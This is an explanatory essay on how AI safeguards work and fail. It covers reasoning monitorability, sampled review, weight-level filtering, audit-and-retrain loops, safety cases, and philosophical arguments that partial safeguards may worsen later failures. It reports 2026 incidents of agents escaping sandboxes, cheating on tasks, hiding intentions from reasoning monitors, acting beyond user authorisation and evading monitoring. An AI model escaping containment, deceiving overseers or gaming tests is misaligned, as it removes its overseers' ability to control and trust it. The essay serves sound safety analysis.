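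OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of two models that cheat, only one of which writes in its reasoning that it intends to. That model is more monitorable. Written reasoning is useful to monitors only while models keep putting the important parts of their plans into it.

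Training can weaken a model's habit of revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. If a grader sees the reasoning and marks a model down for writing that it will cheat, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the grader can't tell which. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see the reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by scientists at Anthropic and elsewhere showing that, even without such pressure, the written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motivations or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

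More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning, just as a person learning to multiply writes down every step but with practice can do it in their head. If a model can plan how to steal credentials without writing out the steps, a monitor that reads its text will find nothing to flag.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. A success rate measured by reading an earlier model's reasoning may therefore be too high for Astra, though the decline doesn't show that the method has stopped working. OpenAI had also said that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so a missed warning could be especially harmful.

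Reading a model's reasoning may therefore work as a safeguard for some number of model generations, but nobody knows how many. A developer can at least measure monitorability in each new model and decide beforehand how low it may fall before the company stops relying on monitoring. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, with monitorability as the main criterion for passing the first limit. OpenAI proposed this because it had found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows.

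Other methods can partly replace the written reasoning. The small detectors in OpenAI's monitoring use activity inside the model instead of its text. OpenAI is still studying whether they catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to an AI reviewer, according to Diario TI. If the detectors miss an attack completely and each part of it has an independent 5% chance of review, the chance that at least one part is reviewed is 5% for a one-part attack and 95% for a 59-part attack. The sample therefore protects much better against long attacks than short ones, and the reviewer still has to recognise what it sees.

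### Safeguards measured in training steps

A company can monitor a model only while it runs the model itself. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download a copy and train away its safeguards in private. Researchers measure how well a model resists this by counting the training steps it takes to restore the dangerous ability. In each step, the attacker shows the model a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly.

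O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text relevant to biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion weights. They then trained the models on such text to see how quickly the models would learn it. The filtered models still resisted substantially after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this further training, more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers had added safeguards only after the main training. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

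A large number of training steps can take little time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which one high-end AI chip can do in roughly nine hours. Collecting that much suitable text would probably take an attacker much longer than the training, so most of the protection may come from the shortage of data.

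O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. The experiment covers one model size and one field of knowledge, and it provides little evidence about attackers who train for longer. The delay may discourage people with little skill or money, but the developer can't use it to respond to a particular attack, because nothing alerts the developer when the attack begins.

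The UK AI Security Institute has found that experts can still defeat the safeguards on some models that companies run themselves, but now need hours instead of minutes. Vassilev proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails is complete.

### Correcting a model until it passes

If every safeguard has gaps, a developer can plan to catch and fix failures repeatedly. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, proposes this for early AI systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. It argues that researchers are unlikely to learn in time how to predict whether a given attempt at alignment will succeed, but can probably detect when one has failed.

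The developer trains a model and then audits it, for example by studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to a point in training before the problem arose, changes the training and tries again. Once a model passes, the developer continues to monitor it during use and looks for the cause of any new warning sign. If the same failure keeps returning, the developer changes the plan.

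Developers already act on some of the failures they find. Anthropic found that early versions of its Claude 3.7 model cheated on programming tasks, and it partly corrected this by changing the training. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing internal access to a model that could work for long periods after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

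A correction can remove the warning sign and leave the cause. Suppose a model cheats because its training rewards any answer that passes an automatic check, and an audit catches it copying answers from a website. Blocking the website stops that copying, but the model may look for the answers elsewhere. Changing the training so that copied answers earn no reward addresses the cause. If the developer repeats only the audit that found the copying, the model passes after either correction, so the developer can't tell whether the cause remains.

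OpenAI's repair of the package server in July closed the routes that the agents had used, but when the hacking test resumed, the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out. The main model's training had sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings for a way around an obstacle. The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

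Retraining until a model passes its audits also makes a pass less convincing. Suppose each attempt at training has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, aligned models always pass the audits, and the audits catch 95% of misaligned ones. About 5% of the models that pass are then misaligned. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of producing an aligned model, about 49% of those that pass are misaligned. A pass takes about two attempts on average in the first case and ten in the second. A developer who needed ten attempts should therefore trust the result less than one who needed two, even with identical audits.

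The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If developers choose corrections by whether the model then passes the audits, they may gradually select for models with problems the audits can't detect. Anthropic's essay acknowledges this risk and suggests, from judgement rather than measurement, that many different, excellent audits might hold up for thousands of rounds of correction, but two or three could fail within a handful. Holding some audits back until the end would give a fairer test, but only once, because correcting a model that fails them makes them part of the selection process too.

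The essay also recommends that researchers deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them past all the audits at once. If one gets through, the audits need improving. If none does, that is only limited evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the ways a model might be misaligned. According to the essay, the whole approach will probably become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people, since they might find ways around the audits that no human tester thought of.

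OpenAI went through part of this loop in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. That fits the bumpers approach if OpenAI finds out what made the model more deceptive. If the next version only scores better on the same tests, the cause may remain.

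### Making the case before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. Companies there often have to make this argument in writing before they run something dangerous, and AI developers have begun to adopt the practice.

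OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

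Many of the guidelines respond directly to the summer's failures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main technical ones:

- Developers should check training tasks for faults and avoid rewarding models that cheat.
- They should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which training must stop.
- They should use versions of the model in training to attack its own sandbox and every service it can reach.
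- They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later.
- Live monitoring should alert someone on call and pause the run automatically before it does harm.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports other guidelines that would have several senior managers review each safety case and let any one of them veto the run. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a top-level alarm in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model, so that they can undo the effects.

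Of these safeguards, automatic pausing matters most for response time, because it limits the delay even when nobody answers the pager. A veto can prevent a dangerous run from starting, but it is useful only if the document gives managers the right evidence. For the 30-minute rule, that evidence would include how quickly the model can do harm in staged attacks, how often monitoring misses the early steps, and how long staff took to stop the model in unannounced drills. Without those figures, a list of safeguards could satisfy a reviewer even if the response would be too slow.

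The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to release. It also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The sandboxes in July had no direct internet access either, but the agents escaped through a service inside the network, so the company still has to find and close indirect routes. The AI commentator thezvi thinks full adoption of the guidelines would be a great improvement but might not be enough.

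The managers who hold the vetoes also work for the company that wants to finish the run. OpenAI's December proposal would have companies show that their safeguards are adequate under shared standards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce those limits and what role governments would have.

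## Can a partial AI safeguard be worse than none?

*AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), argues that a safeguard an AI system will eventually get past can be worse than none. Such a safeguard stops some failures but postpones others. Suppose AI systems keep getting more powerful and one of them is bound to fail. If a safeguard postpones that failure, the system that eventually fails will be more powerful and do more damage.

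### The climber and the chalk

The argument begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. A fall now will break a few bones, but a fall from much higher may kill her. Someone who is sure of all this should not give her the chalk.

Cappelen and colleagues then relax most of these certainties. There may be spikes and pillows on the ground, so a high fall sometimes does less harm than a low one. The argument still works if higher falls are worse on average. For AI, it has four premises:

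- **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur.
- **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safeguard than if we don't.
- **Common Decency:** if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

Together, these imply that we shouldn't provide the safeguard. A failure here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 would not count.

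The argument applies when a safeguard allows a danger to keep growing, much as a levee can encourage a town to grow on land that may flood. It doesn't apply to sterilising a scalpel or locking a door, because neither creates a greater danger later. Maintenance checklists may have helped airlines fly larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but the benefits of air travel easily outweigh that harm.

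Cappelen and colleagues call their conclusion highly implausible and present it as a puzzle. Readers who reject it have to decide which premise is false, while those who accept it might favour banning some kinds of AI research, restricting hardware, or moving effort away from some kinds of safety work.

### When fewer failures mean more damage

A simple model, invented for illustration and not taken from the paper, shows when the argument works. Suppose a failure today would do 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows at a rate g, so a failure after t years does e^(gt) units. Failure has a constant hazard rate h, and people may solve the problem for good at a rate r. The process ends when either happens.

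The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(h + r)t). To get the expected damage, multiply the chance of failing at each moment by the damage at that moment, and add up the results over all time:

expected damage = ∫ h e^(−(h + r)t) e^(gt) dt = h / (h + r − g)

This holds if h + r is greater than g. Otherwise the damage grows at least as fast as the chance of getting that far shrinks, so the expected damage is infinite.

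A safeguard lowers h, which reduces the expected damage if r is greater than g but increases it if r is less than g. The table shows the effect of a safeguard that cuts h from 0.5 to 0.3 when g is 0.2. Each arrow points from the result without the safeguard to the result with it.

| Rate of solving the problem (r) | Chance of ever failing | Average damage if it fails | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
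| 0 | 100% → 100% | 1.67 → 3.00 | 1.67 → 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 83% → 75% | 1.50 → 2.00 | 1.25 → 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 71% → 60% | 1.40 → 1.67 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 56% → 43% | 1.29 → 1.40 | 0.71 → 0.60 |

Certain Failure amounts to setting r to 0. In that case the safeguard nearly doubles the expected damage, as the climber argument predicts. The safeguard also does harm when r is 0.1, even though failure is no longer certain. It helps only if people are likely to solve the problem quickly compared with how fast the danger grows. When r is 0.4, a failure is still worse on average with the safeguard, as the Comparison premise claims, but failure is so much less likely that the safeguard is worth having.

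Nobody has measured these rates for AI, and they are unlikely to be constant. Besides changing h, a safeguard may raise r by giving researchers time to make progress, and may raise g by making AI look safe and attracting investment. With r at 0.4, a safeguard that cuts h to 0.3 but raises g from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the expected damage from 0.71 to 0.75.

The model also sets no limit on how much the damage can grow. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a climber's fall gets no worse once it is high enough to kill her, but they doubt that the damage from AI has such a limit, because an AI system might enslave or torture people as well as kill them. If we count only deaths, the limit is the world's population. Once a failure would reach that limit, delaying it can't make it worse, and the expected damage is the limit multiplied by h/(h + r). Lowering h therefore helps whenever r is above zero.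 If r is zero, lowering h only delays the damage.

Before damage reaches the ceiling, a weak safeguard can do harm even when a strong one would help. Suppose g is 0.2, r is 0.1 and the ceiling is 10 units. Damage then reaches the ceiling after about 11.5 years.

| Hazard rate (h) | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no safeguard) | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 |
| 0.15 | 1.65 |
| 0.05 | 1.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 |

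Cutting the hazard rate from 0.5 to 0.15 would have made things worse, but cutting it to 0.01 would have reduced the expected damage by nearly two thirds. So even when a partial safeguard does harm, the best response may be to strengthen it.

### Can safety improve faster than danger?

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call Optimism, Mitigation and Holism. Optimists reject Certain Failure. They have to argue that safety will improve faster than danger grows, because safeguards that only make disasters rarer also make them later and larger. In the model, this means either a high r or a hazard rate that falls fast enough to leave a real chance of never failing. The paper gives three reasons to doubt that this will happen.

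Bottlenecking is the problem that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator who writes a rule, a programmer who implements it or a switch that cuts the power. These can only be made so reliable, so some yearly risk always remains and failure is eventually certain. But if the lowest achievable risk is one in a million per year, the chance of failure within a century is only about 0.01%. The problem is serious if the lowest achievable risk is a few per cent a year, but the paper gives no estimate of that figure.

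The Perfection Barrier is the idea that each further improvement in safety is harder than the last. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. But a powerful system can do a lot of damage by acting at random.

Safety doesn't always get harder in this way. If filters fail independently and each misses 10% of attacks, adding one more filter cuts the number that get through by a factor of ten. Safety does get harder when safeguards share weaknesses, as when AI judges miss the same dangerous actions. The worst damage probably also requires some precision. OpenAI's agents needed many steps to break into Hugging Face, and staff could have stopped them at any step if they had been watching.

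The last reason, Equilibrium Fluctuation, responds to people who hope to use AI to improve safety. More capable AI can help with both safety and harm, so the balance between them will fluctuate. The paper compares this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, Luthor needs only a brief advantage to cause a disaster, and the later he gets it, the worse the disaster.

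Fluctuations in safety's lead over danger make failure certain only if the lead doesn't tend to grow. Suppose the lead starts at five steps and grows or shrinks by one step each year. If both are equally likely, danger will certainly catch up at some point. But if the lead grows in 60% of years, the chance that danger ever catches up is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13%.

These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't prove that failure is certain. In the model, the safeguard can do harm even if failure isn't certain, so optimists still need evidence that r is greater than g. Nobody has such evidence at present.

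### Softening the fall

People who favour Mitigation accept that AI will fail but reject Getting Worse. They would limit the damage that failure causes. In the model, a measure that halves the damage at every level of power also halves the expected damage, whatever the other rates are.

Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antiviral drugs if an AI system is about to spread a virus, but they doubt it would do much against a final catastrophe. Anyone can make ripples in a pond with a rock, but cancelling them would take extremely precise work, and nobody can bring back the dead. This is a good point about repairing damage, but it has less force against preparations such as backups, evacuation plans and stocks of medicine, which limit the damage and don't have to reverse it.

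They also argue that mitigation could make matters worse by postponing failures, or by making both very early and very late failures more common. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage. A failure equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but does 41 units on average, because the late failure does 81. This is correct, but it leaves out the benefit of the mitigation. If the same measure also halves the damage, the average falls to 20.5, below the original 25.

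According to the paper, some measures both prevent and mitigate. With handles fixed to the rock face, the climber will get higher, but she can also grab one as she falls. Suppose a safeguard cuts h from 0.5 to 0.3 and g from 0.2 to 0.1. Even if r is 0, the expected damage falls from 1.67 to 1.50. A system that automatically pauses a misbehaving AI agent may work the same way. It makes companies more willing to use powerful agents, but it can also cut short the harm when one misbehaves.

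### Looking beyond the first failure

Holists accept that a safeguard makes the first failure worse, but they think the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. The paper describes this as a challenge to the Comparison premise. The objection works better as a challenge to Getting Worse, because holists agree that AI will be more powerful when it first fails and deny only that the world will be worse overall.

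One of the paper's examples shows why a partial safeguard might be better than none. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be 15 times as deadly, but the total number of deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Obviously you should save the village. By the same reasoning, if an AI catastrophe is coming whatever we do, we should at least prevent the smaller disasters before it.

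Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in this way. If the village is destroyed, the town might improve its security, so saving the village could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Safeguards might also bring the final catastrophe forward by attracting money to AI. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the overall effect is complicated.

The climber argument also assumes that a fall ends the climb, just as the model stops at the first failure. If AI development instead continues unchanged after each failure, cutting h from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the total damage over ten years from about 16.0 to 9.6, with g at 0.2. The same cut nearly doubled the expected damage when the first failure ended the process. The climber argument therefore works only if an early failure would stop or slow AI development. Otherwise, preventing a disaster that would kill 10,000 people saves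 those people and has no effect on later damage.

Another kind of holist thinks larger failures teach more. A climber who falls from four feet may learn nothing, while one who breaks an ankle may change how she climbs. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb in a series worse. This reply assumes that one fall has no effect on later climbs, which the holist denies. In a footnote, they admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks only a serious fall would make people give up climbing for good.

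Others point to the benefits of AI before it fails. With r at 0, the model's safeguard raises the average time to failure from 2 years to 3.3 and adds 1.33 units of damage. The safeguard is therefore worth having if a year of using AI is worth more than 1 unit, the damage that a failure would do today. Better medicine might easily make up for a failure that kills 10,000 people, but it is hard to see what could make up for one that kills everybody. Cappelen and colleagues are right to call that a dangerous gamble.

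Some readers object that the climber case leaves out the option of stopping, which many people worried about AI recommend. If developers paused, the damage from a failure would stop growing, so g would be 0 and lowering h would reduce the expected damage whenever r is above zero. Similarly, chalk is useful to a climber who is holding on to a ledge until rescuers arrive. The argument also gives no reason to oppose a pause, since a pause doesn't make AI more powerful before its first failure. Cappelen and colleagues could accept all this, since they mention bans as a possible consequence of their view. Their argument is strongest against safeguards that companies treat as permission to build more powerful AI.

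### Learning from small failures

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes a related argument that doesn't assume certain failure. It describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban it. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 6.25%.

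A ban on AI research may happen only after an accident has convinced people that AI is dangerous, so preventing accidents could make a ban less likely. In one example, a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned the research in time.

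Even a small effect on the chance of a ban could matter a lot. Suppose an accident would kill 100,000 people, and there is otherwise a 10% chance of a later catastrophe that kills 8 billion. If the accident reduced that 10% by one part in 8,000, it would prevent as many deaths on average as it caused. But nobody can estimate such a small effect, or even be sure of its direction. An accident might lead to a ban, or it might lead to a quick repair and a false belief that the problem is solved. A government might also respond by racing to control the technology before its rivals do. Because the effect could go either way, it does not justify a certain loss of 100,000 lives.

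*AI Survival Stories* itself gives reasons to doubt that accidents lead to bans. For a ban to follow, the accident has to be large and clearly caused by AI, with no obvious way to fix the system responsible. The history is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and a few nuclear accidents made it much harder to build reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about 7 million, and governments haven't banned cars or most sources of pollution.

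People can also learn from an accident that a safeguard prevented. In the story, an AI system tried to destroy the city and only the safeguard stopped it. The attempt would frighten the public if they heard about it, and the paper allows that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. The public would miss the warning only if the safeguard worked silently or the company kept the attempt secret. If companies had to record and publish such attempts, the safeguard could save the city and the public would still get most of the warning.

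AI agents were clearly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's first repair soon failed, so the problem was hard to dismiss as a simple bug. The company responded with faster alarms and wider monitoring. This is only one case, but it suggests that a small failure may be more likely to lead to better safeguards than to a ban.

The paper recommends "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident into support for a ban. In a December 2025 reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stressed that this doesn't mean causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. But they write that people who take the idea seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards over licensing AI systems in advance, and they note that the first approach is less likely to prevent accidents. Someone who chose it for that reason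 would come close to allowing accidents.

In their reply to the paper, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that unrest over rapid automation could serve as a warning and build support for a ban without an accident. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that such unrest has usually delayed new technology rather than stopped it for good, as when the Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry. Unrest in one country also puts little pressure on another, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to remove.

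Svarc (2025) also questions how likely the catastrophe is. *Defending Alignment* argues that *AI Survival Stories* fails to support its claim that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with people. If he is right, there is also less reason to believe Certain Failure, at least for the worst kinds of failure. These replies all address *AI Survival Stories*, and the climber argument itself seems to have drawn little response in academic journals so far.

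### Problems that leaders can see

A safeguard could also do harm by removing a reason to delay an AI system's release. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, separates safety problems that company leaders and policymakers understand from those they don't understand or notice. Leaders are unlikely to release a system with a serious unsolved problem that they can see, such as a willingness to help terrorists build biological weapons, but they may well release one whose problems are too obscure for them to recognise. Solving the problems they can see therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the others.

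Suppose researchers will solve the visible problems by 2030 and the hidden ones by 2035, and leaders will release a powerful system as soon as they see no more problems. People then live with the hidden problems for five years. If extra work solves the visible problems by 2028, but the hidden ones still take until 2035, people live with the hidden problems for seven years. The leaders have false assurance because they take seeing no problems as evidence that there are none.

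Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has little value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and may do harm. He thinks the most important task is to make hidden problems visible, and that this is almost as good as solving them. He suggests that researchers who have made one problem visible consider moving on to another that is still hidden.

The argument depends on leaders delaying a release when they see a problem, and several commenters on Dai's essay doubt that leaders do this. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems regardless of visible problems, solving those problems makes the systems safer without bringing the release forward. Dai answers that his argument then applies to whichever problems do delay a release.

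OpenAI's record in 2026 supports both sides. In June, its staff let a hacking test continue even though they knew agents were getting around the restrictions on them, but in September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation is the kind of caution Dai has in mind, but it also illustrates his worry, because the company will have less reason to wait once a later version passes the same tests.

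Another commenter notes that a disaster could begin before release, during testing or training, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Work on visible problems can prevent such failures regardless of how it affects the release date.

Solving a visible problem may also be a necessary step towards solving a hidden one. Dai attributes this reply to Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF, the training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers. For example, researchers who work on making present models behave well may gain knowledge and skills they need for the less visible problem of doing the same for systems whose work people can't judge. Dai questions how much solving the hidden problem depends on solving the visible one, and asks whether it would be better to work on problems that are even less visible.

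The reply is more convincing where researchers can run experiments. One commenter argues that the best time to work on a danger is often just after it becomes visible, because researchers can then reproduce it and test solutions. Dai compares problems that are equally easy to make progress on, but visible problems are usually easier. Research on them can also slow a release, because leaders have a reason to be careful if the results show that attackers defeat every new defence.

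A different criticism is that some solutions make hidden problems worse. One commenter worries about this more than about false confidence, and gives RLHF as the main example. If people reward answers that look right, a model may learn to hide its mistakes instead of avoiding them, which would leave fewer visibly bad answers but more hidden deception. This could happen even if every leader responded sensibly to the evidence they had, because the training would have made that evidence less reliable. But the objection applies only to particular methods, since a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, for example, doesn't teach the model to hide anything.

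The same commenter distrusts any argument for avoiding an improvement because other people will respond to it badly. Dai replies that people already accept such an argument about making AI more capable, which is dangerous largely because someone may release the result too early. The comparison is fair, but it is about which research to do next. Turning off a released system's filter for biological weapons would not undo the release, and it would make the system more dangerous.

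## When is buying time a good reason to adopt a measure?

People often defend measures that delay failure by saying that they buy time. This argument fails if nobody uses the time, or if the danger is just as great when the time runs out. Philosophers have examined the argument closely in the debate about cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

Aircraft could spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. This would cool the planet but leave the greenhouse gases in place. Supporters propose spraying for a few decades to avoid the worst heat while countries cut their emissions. In 2020 Neuber and Ott set out six conditions that such a plan has to meet:

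- The goal is worth reaching.
- The whole plan, including the cuts in emissions, would reach it.
- The spraying can end within a limited time.
- Spraying doesn't lead countries to cut their emissions less.
- No plan without spraying would do as well.
- The plan breaks no other moral rule, and everyone it affects has a fair say.

They treat each condition as necessary, and all six together as enough to make spraying acceptable.

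How long the spraying would last depends on how fast countries cut emissions. Neuber and Ott use a scenario by David Keith, MacMartin and colleagues, in which the particles hold warming to 0.1°C a decade. Spraying would last 40 years with very deep cuts, 160 years with moderate ones, and about 800 years with high emissions. Neuber and Ott accept only the 40-year figure, because nobody can guarantee that governments will cooperate for 160 years.

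Supporters of spraying particles say the world needs it because countries are cutting emissions too slowly, but they can promise to stop soon only if countries cut emissions fast. Neuber and Ott call it a "fatal irony" that spraying may be acceptable only where it is hardly needed.

It is also unclear whether spraying would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Members of citizens' panels who learned about spraying wanted deeper cuts, so that nobody would have to spray. Politicians and companies may react differently, since they would bear more of the cost of those cuts. Neuber and Ott conclude that people should reject a plan that can only partly meet the conditions. This strict rule is easier to defend for a measure that is dangerous to stop.

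### Stopping suddenly

Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.2°C a decade, and spraying particles into the air halves that. After 50 years, the particles offset 0.5°C of warming. If a war then ends the spraying, the particles fall out of the air within a year or two. If the 0.5°C returns over ten years, the planet warms by 0.7°C in that decade, more than three times as fast as if nobody had sprayed. Phasing out the spraying over another 50 years would add only 0.1°C a decade to the warming from greenhouse gases.

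Reflective particles in the stratosphere only hold warming back, so the longer people rely on them while greenhouse gases build up, the worse a sudden stop becomes. By contrast, running a pump on a leaking boat for longer doesn't make stopping it worse. The water rises at its old rate, but the water already pumped out doesn't come back.

Parker and Irvine argued in 2018 that people exaggerate this danger, because temperatures would take a few months to start rising quickly, which would give someone time to resume spraying. That argument is good if one country's aircraft break down, but weaker if a world war or an economic collapse stops the spraying, because the same event could prevent other countries from taking over.

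### What time is worth when nothing else changes

Toby Ord and Adamczewski built a simple model of the value of reducing human extinction risk. The model also gives the value of a delay by itself.

Suppose humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century, and each century it survives has value v. Let V be the expected value of the future, including the present century. Humanity gets none of this value unless it survives this century, in which case it gets v and again faces a future with expected value V. Suppose a safeguard removes a fraction f of this century's risk but leaves later risks unchanged, raising the expected value to V′.

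V = (1 − r)(v + V), so v + V = v/r

V′ = (1 − r + fr)(v + V)

V′ − V = fr × v/r = fv

Removing half of this century's risk adds half a century's value, and removing all of it adds a full century's. The gain doesn't depend on the size of the risk, because when the risk is higher, the safeguard removes more of it but protects a shorter future. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries, and making this century completely safe raises that to five. If the risk is 1%, it raises the value from 99 centuries to 100.

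In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this result against people who believe both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. If the risk is 2% in every century, a project that cuts this century's risk by one percentage point removes half of that risk and adds half a century's value. If the risk is 20% in every century, the same project removes only a twentieth of this century's risk and adds a twentieth of a century's value. In this model, people who think the risk is higher should therefore value a one-point reduction less.

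The result changes completely if later risk falls. If it falls to s from the next century on, humanity's future after surviving this century is worth v/s instead of v/r, and the safeguard adds

f × r × v/s

If the risk is 20% per century now and falls to 0.1% per century after this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 20 centuries' value. If the risk stayed at 20%, the same reduction would add only a tenth of a century's value. The gain is smaller than 20 centuries' value if the dangerous period lasts beyond this century.

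| How long the risk stays at 20% a century before falling to 0.1% | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| This century only | 20 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.39 centuries |
| Forever | 0.1 centuries |

If the danger stays the same after a delay, the delay is worth only the time it adds. Anyone who claims it is worth more has to explain why the danger will be lower afterwards. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports what he calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will soon be very low. Ord is more hopeful because he thinks steady effort can make risk keep falling.

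The best use of the time may be to make the safer period start sooner. In the same example, shortening the dangerous period from ten centuries to five adds the value of about 219 centuries, while removing a tenth of this century's risk adds the value of 2.8.

### What AI companies did with their pauses

Several AI companies bought time in 2026 by pausing work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

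OpenAI announced its monitoring requirements and the 30-minute rule in the same month. During the escape on 20 September, the alarm came quickly but the automatic shutdown failed, which showed that August's work had improved detection more than the response.

OpenAI's second pause was wider, covering the training of its most capable models and most other work in which those models used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI spent the time repairing its defences and its monitoring and shutdown systems, and had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It resumed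 training on 1 October.

OpenAI had kept some network connections for logging, measurement and signing in. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of these services. OpenAI will keep training its most advanced models without internet access until it thinks it has adequate safeguards. InfoCom reports that the models practise on stored copies of web pages instead, and that OpenAI couldn't establish the exact route the model had used on 20 September. If so, it was sensible to close off the whole internet, because a repair aimed at one suspected route might have missed the real one.

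Eleven days were enough to find and repair many weaknesses, but outsiders had not confirmed all the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October.

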